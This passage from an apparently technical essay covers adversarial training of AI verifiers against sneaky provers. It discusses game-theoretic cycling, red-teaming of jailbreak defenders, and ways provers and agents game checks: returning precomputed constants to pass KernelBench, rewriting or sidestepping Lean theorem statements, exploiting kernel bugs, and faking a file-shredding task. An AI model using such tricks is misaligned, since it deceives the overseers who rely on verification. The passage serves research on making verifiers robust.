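Carlini took part in three of the four re-evaluations. He also worked on the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 language-model defences tested. Some of these defences involved training the model on examples of attacks, and others used a separate model to screen text, much as the detectors of 2017 screened images.

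Adversarial training probably worked for images because it could search thoroughly for attacks within an agreed limit, under which each pixel could change by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Text has no agreed equivalent of that limit, so a verifier that reads free-form solutions cannot count on such a thorough search.

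## Does repeated training converge or go in circles?

No one can search every possible wrong solution in a single round, so verifier training relies on repeated rounds. According to game theory, this process can converge, cycle back to earlier states, or keep making progress without reaching an end.

### Best responses and exploitability

Let $u(s,v)$ be the share of wrong solutions from sneaky prover $s$ that verifier $v$ accepts. The prover wants this number to be high and the verifier wants it to be low, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The prover's best response to $v$ maximises $u(s,v)$, and the verifier's best response to $s$ minimises it. (Assume that every allowed verifier accepts enough correct solutions.)

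A pair $(s^*,v^*)$ is an equilibrium if each strategy is a best response to the other:

$$u(s,v^*)\;\le\;u(s^*,v^*)\;\le\;u(s^*,v)\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and } v.$$

The middle term is the value of the game, $u^*$. The exploitability of a verifier is how much more than this a best-responding prover gets:

$$\text{exploitability}(v)=\max_s u(s,v)-u^*.$$

Nobody can compute the maximum or the value for a neural verifier. Training a fresh prover gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

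### Three exploit classes and two guards

Suppose a learned version of the cookie checker has three possible exploit classes: lists of many answers, lost signs (−6) and lost units ("6 dozen"). It can guard against only two, because a third guard would make a network of its size reject too many correct solutions. The prover uses one class at a time and succeeds if the verifier doesn't guard against it.

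Suppose the verifier starts with guards against lists and lost signs but not lost units. The prover's best response is to drop the unit. Retraining the verifier on that exploit adds a guard against lost units but removes the one against lists, so the next prover submits lists. Retraining restores the guard against lists but removes the one against lost signs, so the third prover drops the sign. Retraining then restores the guard against lost signs but removes the one against lost units, which produces the original verifier again. Each retrained verifier blocks the prover it has just trained against, but every newly trained prover succeeds every time.

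A verifier that chooses uniformly at random which of the three classes to leave open accepts any exploit with probability 1/3. No prover can raise that rate, and no verifier of this capacity can lower it against a prover that uses the three classes equally often, so the value of the game is 1/3. Any fixed verifier has an exploitability of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while the randomising verifier has an exploitability of zero. The randomising verifier is still far from sound, since it accepts a third of the wrong solutions.

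Randomising works only if the prover cannot tell which verifier was drawn. If the developer draws one of the three verifiers and uses it for a whole training run, the prover soon learns from its rewards which class is open, and its success rate climbs to 100%. The developer therefore has to draw again for every solution.

If the verifier has capacity for all three guards, the process ends, because the first three provers each find one exploit class and the fourth finds none. If there are unlimited exploit classes and the verifier has room for a guard against each, the process never ends or repeats, because every new prover finds another class while the old ones stay blocked.

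The developer can tell these cases apart by testing the latest verifier against both old and new provers:

| Regime | Earlier provers | A newly trained prover |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Do no better than the value of the game | Does no better either |
| Cycling | Some succeed again | Succeeds |
| Endless progress | Stay blocked | Succeeds |

The nine rounds of adversarial training in Go fit the last row, since old adversaries mostly stayed beaten while each new one usually won. But nine rounds cannot show whether the supply of exploits is unlimited or large but finite.

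### Where theory guarantees convergence

A two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies always has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. In *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play* (1951), Brown proposed a simple way to find one. In each round, each player adopts the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that these averages approach an equilibrium.

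The guarantee applies to the average strategies, not the latest ones, which may keep changing forever. Under fictitious play in the three-class game, the verifier leaves each class open about a third of the time in the long run, but at any moment the current version leaves one particular class open. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy a random mixture of all past verifiers.

Checkability training follows about half of Brown's procedure, since its verifiers train on solutions from all earlier provers but each prover trains only against the latest verifier. This isn't enough in the three-class game, because once provers have used lost units and lists, the verifier guards against both and the next prover drops the sign.

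The double-oracle method, from *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003), keeps a pool of strategies for each player:

1. Start with one or more strategies in each pool.
2. Work out how every verifier in the pool does against every prover in the pool, and find the equilibrium mixture of this smaller game.
3. Find each player's best response to the opponent's mixture, considering all possible strategies.
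4. Add the best responses to the pools and return to step 2. Stop when neither improves on the current mixture.

The method must end in a finite game, since every repetition adds at least one strategy, and the final mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. In the three-class game, it goes as follows:

| Step | Classes that pooled verifiers leave open | Classes that pooled provers use | Verifier's mixture leaves open | Success of pooled provers | Success of a new prover |
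|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unit | Unit | Unit | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | Unit, list | Unit | List | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | Unit, list | Unit, list | Each half the time | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | Unit, list, sign | Unit, list | Sign | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | Unit, list, sign | Unit, list, sign | Each a third of the time | 33% | 33% |

At steps 1 and 3, the verifier blocks every known attack but no new ones. Its exploitability rises between steps 2 and 3, even though the method is one step from the equilibrium. A dip in robustness between rounds, such as the one the gated reward produced in checkability training, therefore doesn't prove that the procedure has failed.

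*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which adapt this method to games too large for exact calculation. PSRO trains each best response by reinforcement learning and fills in the table of results by playing the strategies against each other. The developer chooses how to weight the strategies in the pool. An equilibrium mixture gives an approximate double-oracle method, equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives the alternating best responses described above, which cycled.

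*Peer Pressure* (2026) presents a method for training populations of attackers and defenders for code security. It describes PSRO and league training as methods that draw opponents from a population. Its researchers know of no earlier method for adaptive security that evolves populations on both sides, which suggests that the procedures with the best guarantees have rarely been used in this area.

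### Why gradient play can circle

Neural networks learn in small steps, not by jumping to a best response. Small steps can still go in circles, as a smaller game shows. Suppose there are only two exploit classes, lists and lost signs, and the verifier can guard against one. It leaves lists open with probability $\tfrac12+x$, and the prover uses lists with probability $\tfrac12+y$. The prover's success rate is then

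$$u=\tfrac12+2xy,$$

and the equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. Each player follows its own gradient, so the verifier changes $x$ at a rate of $-2y$ and the prover changes $y$ at a rate of $2x$. The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, then changes at a rate of $2x(-2y)+2y(2x)=0$. The two players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. If they take simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ instead of moving continuously, each step multiplies the squared distance by $1+4\eta^2$, so they spiral outwards.

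Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) proved a much more general result in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*. Their result covers a broad family of gradual learning rules in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every strategy some probability. In continuous time, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often. Each player's average strategy still converges, as in fictitious play.

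### Progress and cycles in one game

Real games usually mix progress and cycles. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) showed that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each strategy has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between ratings, so learning to beat the latest opponent also helps against all weaker ones. In a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, every strategy's gains against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others, so training against the latest opponent brings no overall improvement.

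They study games in which both players choose from the same strategies. A verifier and a prover choose from different ones, but one can treat each player as a team of one verifier and one prover, and score a match between two teams by the difference in how well each prover does against the other team's verifier.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games are shaped like a spinning top, narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in samples of strategies from games such as tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II. They also proved that if the pool of opponents contains every strategy at one level, a new strategy that beats the whole pool must belong to a higher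 level. A small pool may therefore be enough to guarantee progress near perfect play but not in the middle, where a level can contain a great many strategies.

If verifier training has this shape, it might cycle in early rounds but not in later ones. Nobody has measured this for verifiers, and the cyclic attacks on KataGo suggest that a strong system may not be near the narrow top.

### Which assumptions neural verifiers break

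The double-oracle method ends because the players run out of strategies. A neural network has so many possible settings that running out of them could take longer than any developer can train.

The guarantees also need true best responses, while reinforcement learning finds approximate ones at best. The method stops when a new prover fails to beat the current verifier, whether the verifier is at equilibrium or the prover got stuck. For example, *MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests so that they get past a defender model trained to refuse them, and freezes each model while the other trains. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this attacker on four models that the attacker had not trained against. Its average success rate was 43.9% after 150 training steps but only 14.3% after 300, below the 33.5% of an untrained attacker.

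After 300 training steps, the attacker succeeded 3.8% of the time against the defender it had trained with. The untrained attacker succeeded 10.5% of the time against the same defender, and an attacker trained by Yu and colleagues succeeded 16.3% of the time. The defender therefore looked strong partly because its training opponent had become worse.

Another assumption is that the game is zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that it should not be. If the attacker's reward is the exact opposite of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker only when a harmful request gets an answer or a harmless one gets a refusal. Similarly, a sneaky prover rewarded for every verifier error might learn to write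 solutions that the answer key mislabels.

Paulus and colleagues also show that their game has a single equilibrium if each model can choose its output for each input separately. The defender's best reply to a request does not depend on which attacker wrote it, so one strategy is best against all attackers. Likewise, a verifier that could score every possible solution separately would only have to score each one correctly. The three-class game cycles because the guards share one network's limited capacity, so a larger verifier may be less prone to cycling.

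### Training against all past adversaries

The usual remedy for cycling is to keep all past adversaries, or their attacks, and train each new verifier on a mixture of them. In the three-class game, this stops the verifier from dropping its guard against an old exploit class when it learns to guard against a new one, provided it can guard against both at once. But the mixture contains only the exploit classes that earlier provers have used, so it cannot teach the verifier about any others.

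Yu and colleagues built a version of this for language models. Every attack that succeeds enters a pool with a count of its successes $a$ and failures $b$, and its estimated threat is

$$\frac{1+a}{2+a+b}.$$

A new attack has one success and no failures, so it starts at 2/3. Before each round, all counts shrink by 10%, because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed. The defender then trains on a mixture of fresh attacks and attacks from the pool. Random draws favour the most threatening attacks but sometimes select one with few recorded trials, so a single lucky refusal does not remove an attack from training.

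Yu and colleagues tested for forgetting by matching attackers and defenders from different rounds. Attackers from earlier rounds than the defender succeeded at most 1.88% of the time, compared with 1.56% to 3.44% for attackers from the same round. Against any given opponent, later attackers and later defenders both did better than earlier ones, so there was no sign of a cycle. However, the percentages fit a test of 320 requests, which would mean they represent only 5 to 11 successes.

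The same defender, trained only on single messages, did much worse against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. The attacker tried ten strategies per request, and at least one worked on 79.1% of requests, down from 94.9% before training. The success rate per strategy fell from 50.7% to 37.5%. The defender gained some protection against the new attack family, but far less than its near-perfect protection against old attackers. Yu and colleagues also rewarded their attacker for varied strategies, so even this improvement may not be due to the pool.

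### Continuous self-play and alternating rounds

In online self-play, the attacker and the defender train at the same time instead of in rounds, each against the other's current version. Most of the evidence comes from models that learn to refuse harmful requests. Like a verifier, these models must tell bad inputs from good ones that look similar. But they must also write an answer, and their training reward usually comes from another model that judges the answer, not from an answer key.

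In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use one model as both attacker and defender. They prove that at equilibrium the defender answers every possible request safely. The proof resembles the soundness proof for checkability training, but it also relies on a plain refusal always earning zero, so the defender can always get at least that much. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

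In their experiments, self-play worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. For a model with 14 billion parameters, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 51.4% after training on fixed attacks and 27.2% after self-play. The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect on its training data, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. When an attacker was trained against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks relied on one tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. These results show the value of an opponent that adapts, which alternating rounds also provide.

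Paulus and colleagues train two separate models at the same time because they consider alternating training inefficient and potentially unstable. They tested several parts of their method on a seven-billion-parameter model, again using WildJailbreak attacks. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with the full method and 16.6% of the time when the attacker did not learn to attack better during training. Averaging had a much larger effect. Both models normally generate their training data with a moving average of their recent weights, and attack success rose to 49.5% when they used only the latest weights. This resembles the theory, in which averages converge while the latest strategies go in circles. But an average of recent weights is not an average of all past play, and Paulus and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that averaging keeps a model from overfitting to recent changes.

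*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of schedules. It tested switching between attacker and defender every ten training steps against switching after every step, with three runs of each. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with ten-step turns and 22.9% with one-step turns. On another collection of attacks, it was 22.9% with ten-step turns and 28.2% with one-step turns. The difference was within one standard deviation on all four tests. Checkability training uses thousands of steps per round, far more than ten, so this experiment cannot settle whether full rounds are better or worse than continuous play.

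Comparing different studies does not favour either schedule. All the results below are for the same seven-billion-parameter defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and WildJailbreak attacks:

| Study | Players | Schedule | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One model in both roles | Continuous | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Two models | Continuous | 69.6% | 8.5% |
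| *MAGIC* | Two models | Alternating | 70.1% | 19.8% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Two models | Alternating every ten steps | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Two models | Alternating, with a pool of past attacks | 70.1% | 6.8% |

The best and second-best results come from different schedules. The studies also differ in their judges, rewards and training data, and success rates before training differ by up to 17 points for the same model, so small gaps in the last column mean little. The method that uses one model in both roles did worst. This fits the argument by Paulus and colleagues that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

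Stable training curves don't prove that training has reached an equilibrium. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, both models' rewards fluctuated and then settled after about 500 steps. But over the same training, the attacker's methods narrowed to a few ways of framing a request, and two techniques meant to prevent this did not solve it. The rewards may have settled because the attacker had stopped exploring. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the narrow training may explain why the defender was noticeably weaker against a collection of hand-written attacks in a different style.

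### Which equilibria training can reach

Even if training converges, it may converge to the wrong equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study games in which a verifier and a prover exchange several messages before the verifier accepts or rejects. They proved that a pair of strategies forms a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium that also underlies checkability training. In symbols, the verifier's parameters $\theta_v$ have to satisfy

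$$\theta_v\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\theta_p\in E(\theta)}L_v(\theta,\theta_p),$$

where $E(\theta)$ is the set of the prover's best responses to $\theta$ and $L_v$ is the verifier's loss. "Valid" is a weak standard here, as the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one need only add up to less than 1.

Hammond and Adam-Day also found that the equilibria of Anil and colleagues' one-message game match valid proof systems only under restrictions, such as a prover that never randomises. They constructed a problem for which a valid protocol exists but where, without these restrictions, being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pair of strategies to be valid.

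Their positive result depends on the loss $L_v$ measuring the verifier's worst error on any input, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error over a sample. Low average error implies low worst-case error only if the problem is regular enough. One could instead add another adversary to choose the hardest inputs, but it would have to be good at finding them.

Training also has to find an equilibrium in which the verifier leads. One approach is to let the prover learn much faster than the verifier, so that the prover stays close to its best response. In the two-class game above, a prover that fully adapts after each small change by the verifier succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+|x|$. The verifier can then reduce this probability by moving $x$ towards zero, and the circling stops. Checkability training does train the prover for a long time against a frozen verifier, but it then retrains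 the verifier from scratch, which can change the verifier a lot at once.

For neural networks, the known convergence results are only local. At most, they guarantee that training will approach a suitable equilibrium if it starts close enough, and that the prover at that equilibrium cannot improve through small changes. The verifier could still be vulnerable to a new prover with a completely different exploit, as the Go engine was to adversaries that started from an earlier checkpoint. The update rule behind the local guarantee also requires a calculation that is infeasible for large networks, and a common approximation may fail to converge.

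Hammond and Adam-Day tested their games on a task in which GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, decided whether a program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Over eight rounds, they retrained both models from scratch on the data from all previous rounds. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with a verifier that trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols also beat the lone verifier on this measure. But these runs used the provers that had trained alongside the verifier, so they do not show how the verifier would do against a new prover. The experiments also left out the training methods that the theory recommends, which Hammond and Adam-Day list as a limitation.

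## Can a verifier be robust when its possible errors cannot be listed?

The double-oracle method is guaranteed to end only in finite games, and open-ended problems are not finite games. A more capable prover may make kinds of mistakes that weaker provers never made, so nobody can list in advance every way a wrong solution can look right.

### What may the attacker submit?

Gilmer and colleagues sort threat models by what the attacker may submit. In the strictest, the attacker is given an ordinary input and may make only changes that nobody would notice. A looser model allows any change that preserves the content. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. A still looser model lets the attacker create an input from scratch, provided that it looks genuine to a person or carries some payload. Spam,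 for instance, has to advertise something, and malware has to run. The loosest model allows any input.

A sneaky prover is a loosely constrained adversary. It writes its solution from scratch, and the solution only has to give a wrong answer or leave the task undone.

Most image research has kept to attacks inside a norm ball, partly because a computer can score any number of them without asking a person. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the rest of the input space is hard to evaluate automatically. They also tested how far protection extends beyond the ball in Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken inside its ball. When they changed only the background pixels, leaving the digits readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

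*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a defender submits a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the code and weights and may submit any picture, not only slightly altered versions of existing ones. An attack succeeds if the model confidently gives the wrong answer and every human judge agrees on what the picture shows. One such mistake breaks the defence, and the main prize goes to the first defence that lasts 90 days. The model may abstain on any of the attackers' pictures, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. In the terms used for verifiers, the contest requires perfect soundness and at least 80% completeness.

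Brown and colleagues also estimated what share of all possible images lies within 16 steps of any picture in the ImageNet test set. Their formula gives less than one in $10^{47000}$ (the paper prints $10^{4494}$, which seems to be an error).

The contest doesn't need a distance measure because people agree at a glance whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Brown and colleagues exclude ambiguous pictures, and they concede that a model may be able to avoid all confident mistakes only on unambiguous tasks. A verifier often has to judge a long argument or a large program on which even experts would need hours to agree. Its attacker is as unrestricted as an attacker in the contest, but its developer can't cheaply hire people to judge which attacks succeeded.

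### Does every exploit need its own patch?

The pessimistic argument is that a developer can train a verifier on only finitely many attacks, but there are infinitely many possible exploits, so some will always remain and a capable attacker will find one.

Every training set is finite, so this argument would rule out all generalization from examples. But learners do sometimes generalize. A child who has practised a few dozen long additions can do new ones. The argument needs a further premise, that each exploit, or at least each exploit class, needs its own patch.

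Some verifiers can rule out errors that nobody has listed. In the sorting task, a catalogue of bad outputs, such as lists with one item missing or two items swapped, would never be complete. A verifier can instead check that no item is larger than the next one and that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. These two checks reject all of the infinitely many wrong outputs for the lists the verifier tries. The verifier can still be fooled by a function that works only on those lists, or by one that tampers with the verifier.

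A learned verifier could in principle do the same by learning to check the property that makes a solution correct. The evidence so far is mixed on whether adversarial training teaches this. In Kirchner and colleagues' later rounds, the sneaky prover had to hide a single bad division inside an otherwise sensible solution, which suggests that the verifier had learned to check at least some of the arithmetic. But the Go engine went through nine rounds against cyclic groups without learning the general rule that amateurs apply reliably, which is to capture the stones inside the loop in time. So a property that is easy to state can still be hard for a network to learn from attacks.

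I would therefore not treat the pessimistic argument as a proof, but it seems a fair description of verifiers that learn what past attacks looked like.

### How much has an attacker not shown yet?

Even without a list of exploits, a developer can estimate how often one particular attacker would produce something new. Suppose the developer freezes a verifier, collects 200 successful attacks from one attacker and sorts them into exploit classes. Thirty of the attacks turn out to be the only members of their class. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next successful attack belongs to a class not yet in the collection is

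$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{30}{200}=15\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of classes that appear exactly once and $n$ is the number of attacks.

Thirty of the 200 attacks are the only ones in their class, so 15% of the attacks would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next attack is in almost the same position, so the chance that it belongs to a new class is also about 15%. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, recount that Alan Turing devised the formula while working on the Enigma code and that his colleague Good, who published it in 1953, later forgot Turing's own justification.

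If training a verifier closes every class in the collection and the attacker doesn't change its behavior, about 15% of the attacks that used to succeed will still succeed. For example, a 60% success rate would fall to 9%.

The estimate is rough at this sample size. If ten classes appear exactly twice ($f_2=10$), the approximate 95% interval that Chang and colleagues discuss is

$$15\%\pm\frac{1.96\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}}{n}=15\%\pm 7\ \text{points}.$$

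*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a stricter guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds whatever the true frequencies are. With 200 attacks, its margin of error is 36 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 10,000 attacks.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this kind of estimate to software testing, treating each test input as an insect caught in a forest and the program behaviour it triggers as the insect's species. Böhme ran an automatic tester on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate, even though the tester favours inputs similar to those that have already revealed new behaviour. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) also gives formulas for predicting what further testing would find. With the counts above, at least 45 or so classes remain unseen, and another 200 attacks on the same frozen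 verifier would lower the 15% to about 8%. A developer can use these figures to decide whether another batch is worth the money.

The Good-Turing estimate depends heavily on how the developer sorts exploits into classes. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to machine-learning systems in use, makes the definition of a "species" a key step. If the developer puts an exploit that lists seven answers and one that lists twenty in different classes, the number of classes seen only once rises, and so does the estimate. If every exploit is classed as a "formatting trick", the estimate drops to nearly zero. A sensible rule is to put two exploits in the same class when a single repair would close both.

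The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent draws from a fixed source, which is not true of a sneaky prover in training. The prover may find one trick and repeat it 200 times, in which case the estimate is 0% and the developer learns almost nothing from it. Sampling from many separately trained provers would be better but would take much more compute.

### Why the estimate does not transfer

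The 15% applies to only one attacker. Suppose the verifier always accepts "6 dozen", but the first attacker never happens to drop a unit. A second attacker, built on another model, drops the unit in 80% of its successful attacks. At least 80% of its successes then fall into a class missing from the first attacker's collection. Both figures are correct, but the 200 attacks don't show how another attacker would divide its attempts. Böhme likewise limits his hypothesis to the tester's own search space.

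If the attacker keeps training after the repairs, only the unseen classes will earn it any reward, so reinforcement learning will push it towards them. The 9% would be a fair forecast for an attacker that had stopped learning, but it is probably a serious underestimate for one that continues.

### Smaller steps and narrower formats

If a developer can't list the possible errors, it may help to change the task so that fewer kinds of error are possible. One way is to ask for a chain of small steps and have the verifier judge each step separately. If every step is valid and the chain ends by answering the question, the answer is right. The verifier then only has to catch invalid steps and chains that don't end by answering the question, and invalid steps come in fewer kinds than wrong solutions do.

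The second condition is easy to forget. In Kim and Lee's library problem, every step of the sneaky translator's solution was valid, but the solution stopped before the last addition.

Checking each step makes a verifier less complete, because one wrongly rejected step is enough to reject a correct solution. If errors are independent, a verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps will reject about 18% of correct 20-step solutions ($1-0.99^{20}$). An attacker needs to get only one bad step accepted and can put it where the verifier is weakest, so average accuracy over all steps is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed.

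A narrow output format helps more, as it did for the cookie checker. If the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999, the developer can test the verifier on all 999 wrong answers to each problem. The remaining errors are cases where the prover gives the right answer without doing the work.

KernelBench's verifier checks whether a program's output matches a reference within some tolerance. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* collects 15 published exploit strategies, three of which rely on the statistics of the test inputs. Some tasks ask for the average error over a large batch of random numbers. That average barely changes between runs, so a program can calculate the expected value in advance and return it as a constant. Another strategy returns zeros where the true output is always close to zero, which gives output in the right format and within tolerance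 even though the program has computed nothing.

### Formal proof

Formal proof narrows the range of possible errors the most. The prover writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Fluent or confident writing does not affect the check. If the kernel works as intended, it rejects every wrong proof of a given statement, including those nobody has thought of. This is worst-case robustness over an infinite set, and it requires no adversarial training. Errors can still arise in two places, the statement being proved and the software that checks the proof.

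A formal statement can be wrong without anyone cheating. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so "1150 / 400 = 2" is a theorem. Someone who carelessly translates a paint problem into Lean could get a valid proof that two gallons are enough when the job takes 2.875.

Provers also change the statement they are asked to prove. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on a model that writes Lean proofs, lists this among several tricks. One competition problem asks for a proof that a certain set must contain every positive whole number. The cheating version keeps the theorem's name, replaces its content with "true if and only if true", and proves that in one line. Another trick inserts a command that makes Lean stop reading the file before it reaches the real theorem. A third adds a contradiction as an axiom, from which anything can be proved. Simple rules stop all three.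 For example, the verifier can insert the original statement itself and reject any proof that uses unapproved axioms.

A gap in what the theorem covers is harder to spot. A 2026 blog post, *who watches the watchers*, describes automatic testing of lean-zip, a compression program with correctness proofs in Lean. The testing found one bug in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs run on, and another in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which used a size written in the file without checking it. Presumably the theorems did not cover that part.

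The checking software has failed at several levels. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let the search command `apply?` report success when no theorem had passed the kernel. At least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) depended on it. This is the most worrying of these failures for anyone who uses Lean to supply a training reward, because an ordinary prover produced the false proofs without anyone looking for a bug. The paper recommends the strictest available checking for such rewards. One tool for this, comparator, accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids commands that bypass the kernel.

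*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) presented a few nonsensical lines that Lean marked as correct. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company had found a fault in a function outside Lean's kernel that extracts pieces of text.

The kernel itself has had soundness bugs. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of anything. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug mattered little to careful users because it did not affect comparator. But three days later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. On 28 July another researcher reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix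 within an hour of his report.

Comparator did not stop that false proof. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug. But nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore makes an attack harder without ruling it out, and it can also expose errors in the first. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains another false proof, which the official kernel still accepted on 1 August and other kernels rejected.

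All of this is still patching known exploits, but patching works much better here than with a learned verifier because the code is limited in size and each repair protects every theorem checked afterwards. People searching for bugs found all the kernel faults above whose discovery is on record. Nobody has reported a prover finding one on its own during training, but given how much AI tools helped those people, I would not count on that lasting.

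Formal proof helps only where somebody can write down precisely what a correct answer is. People can do this for mathematics and some software, but nobody knows how to do it for good advice.

### When right and wrong work look the same

In some tasks, even a skilled verifier lacks the evidence it needs. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to shred a file, which means overwriting its contents several times before deleting it. Simply deleting the file does not complete the task, but the tests run inside a container without access to the underlying file system, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* notes that both methods leave "identical observable state" there.

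Let $P$ be the distribution of evidence that correct work leaves behind, and $Q$ the distribution that wrong work leaves behind. If a verifier accepts the evidence in some set $A$, it rejects correct work with probability $1-P(A)$ and accepts wrong work with probability $Q(A)$. The two error rates add up to

$$1-P(A)+Q(A)\;\ge\;1-d(P,Q),$$

where $d$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set. For shredding, $P$ and $Q$ are the same and $d$ is 0, so the errors add up to 100%. The verifier can accept everyone, reject everyone or toss a coin. Neither training nor a larger model changes the sum.

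Less extreme cases are probably common. If deleting without shredding left a visible trace 30% of the time, and shredding never did, the two error rates would still add up to at least 70%. The attacker also controls $Q$, so a sneaky prover that learns to remove the trace brings the sum back to 100%.

This also limits what narrow formats can do. A verifier that receives only the number 6 for the cookie problem cannot distinguish a solution from a lucky guess, because the format that removed the exploits also removed the working steps.

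The only remedy is to collect different evidence. For the shredding task, that could be the host machine's record of what the agent's programs wrote to the disk. A log kept inside the container would not be enough, because the agent could replace the shredding program with a fake of the same name, as other agents did with the tool that reports screen resolutions.

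## Do more varied adversaries give broader robustness?

If nobody can list all of a verifier's possible errors, the developer can still train it on as wide a range of them as possible. Tseng and colleagues recommended this for Go after nine training rounds that each added only one adversary. The hope is that a system trained on many kinds of attack will also withstand kinds it wasn't trained on.

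Most of the evidence comes from chat models, not verifiers. An attack on a chat model is a prompt, and it succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) also hardened a text classifier, the closest thing to a verifier in this research. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) hardened agents that play simple games.

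### Why one attacker settles on one exploit

Suppose a sneaky prover has two exploits against a learned version of the cookie checker. The verifier accepts lists of many answers 90% of the time and answers with a lost unit 80% of the time. If the prover writes lists with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.9p+0.8(1-p)=0.8+0.1p,$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Reinforcement learning therefore shifts the prover towards lists. As it writes fewer answers with lost units, it also gets fewer chances to be rewarded for them. In the end it writes only lists, although the other exploit is almost as good. The developer collects thousands of lists, and the next verifier learns nothing about units.

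In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to attack Gemma-2b-it, a chat model. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote almost the same prompt every time. It worked 98% of the time against Gemma-2b-it but never against nine of ten other chat models. An attacker also rewarded for novelty found no prompts that worked on Gemma-2b-it.

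### Keeping the best attack in every cell

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from each other. One such method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Applied to a verifier, it would work like this:

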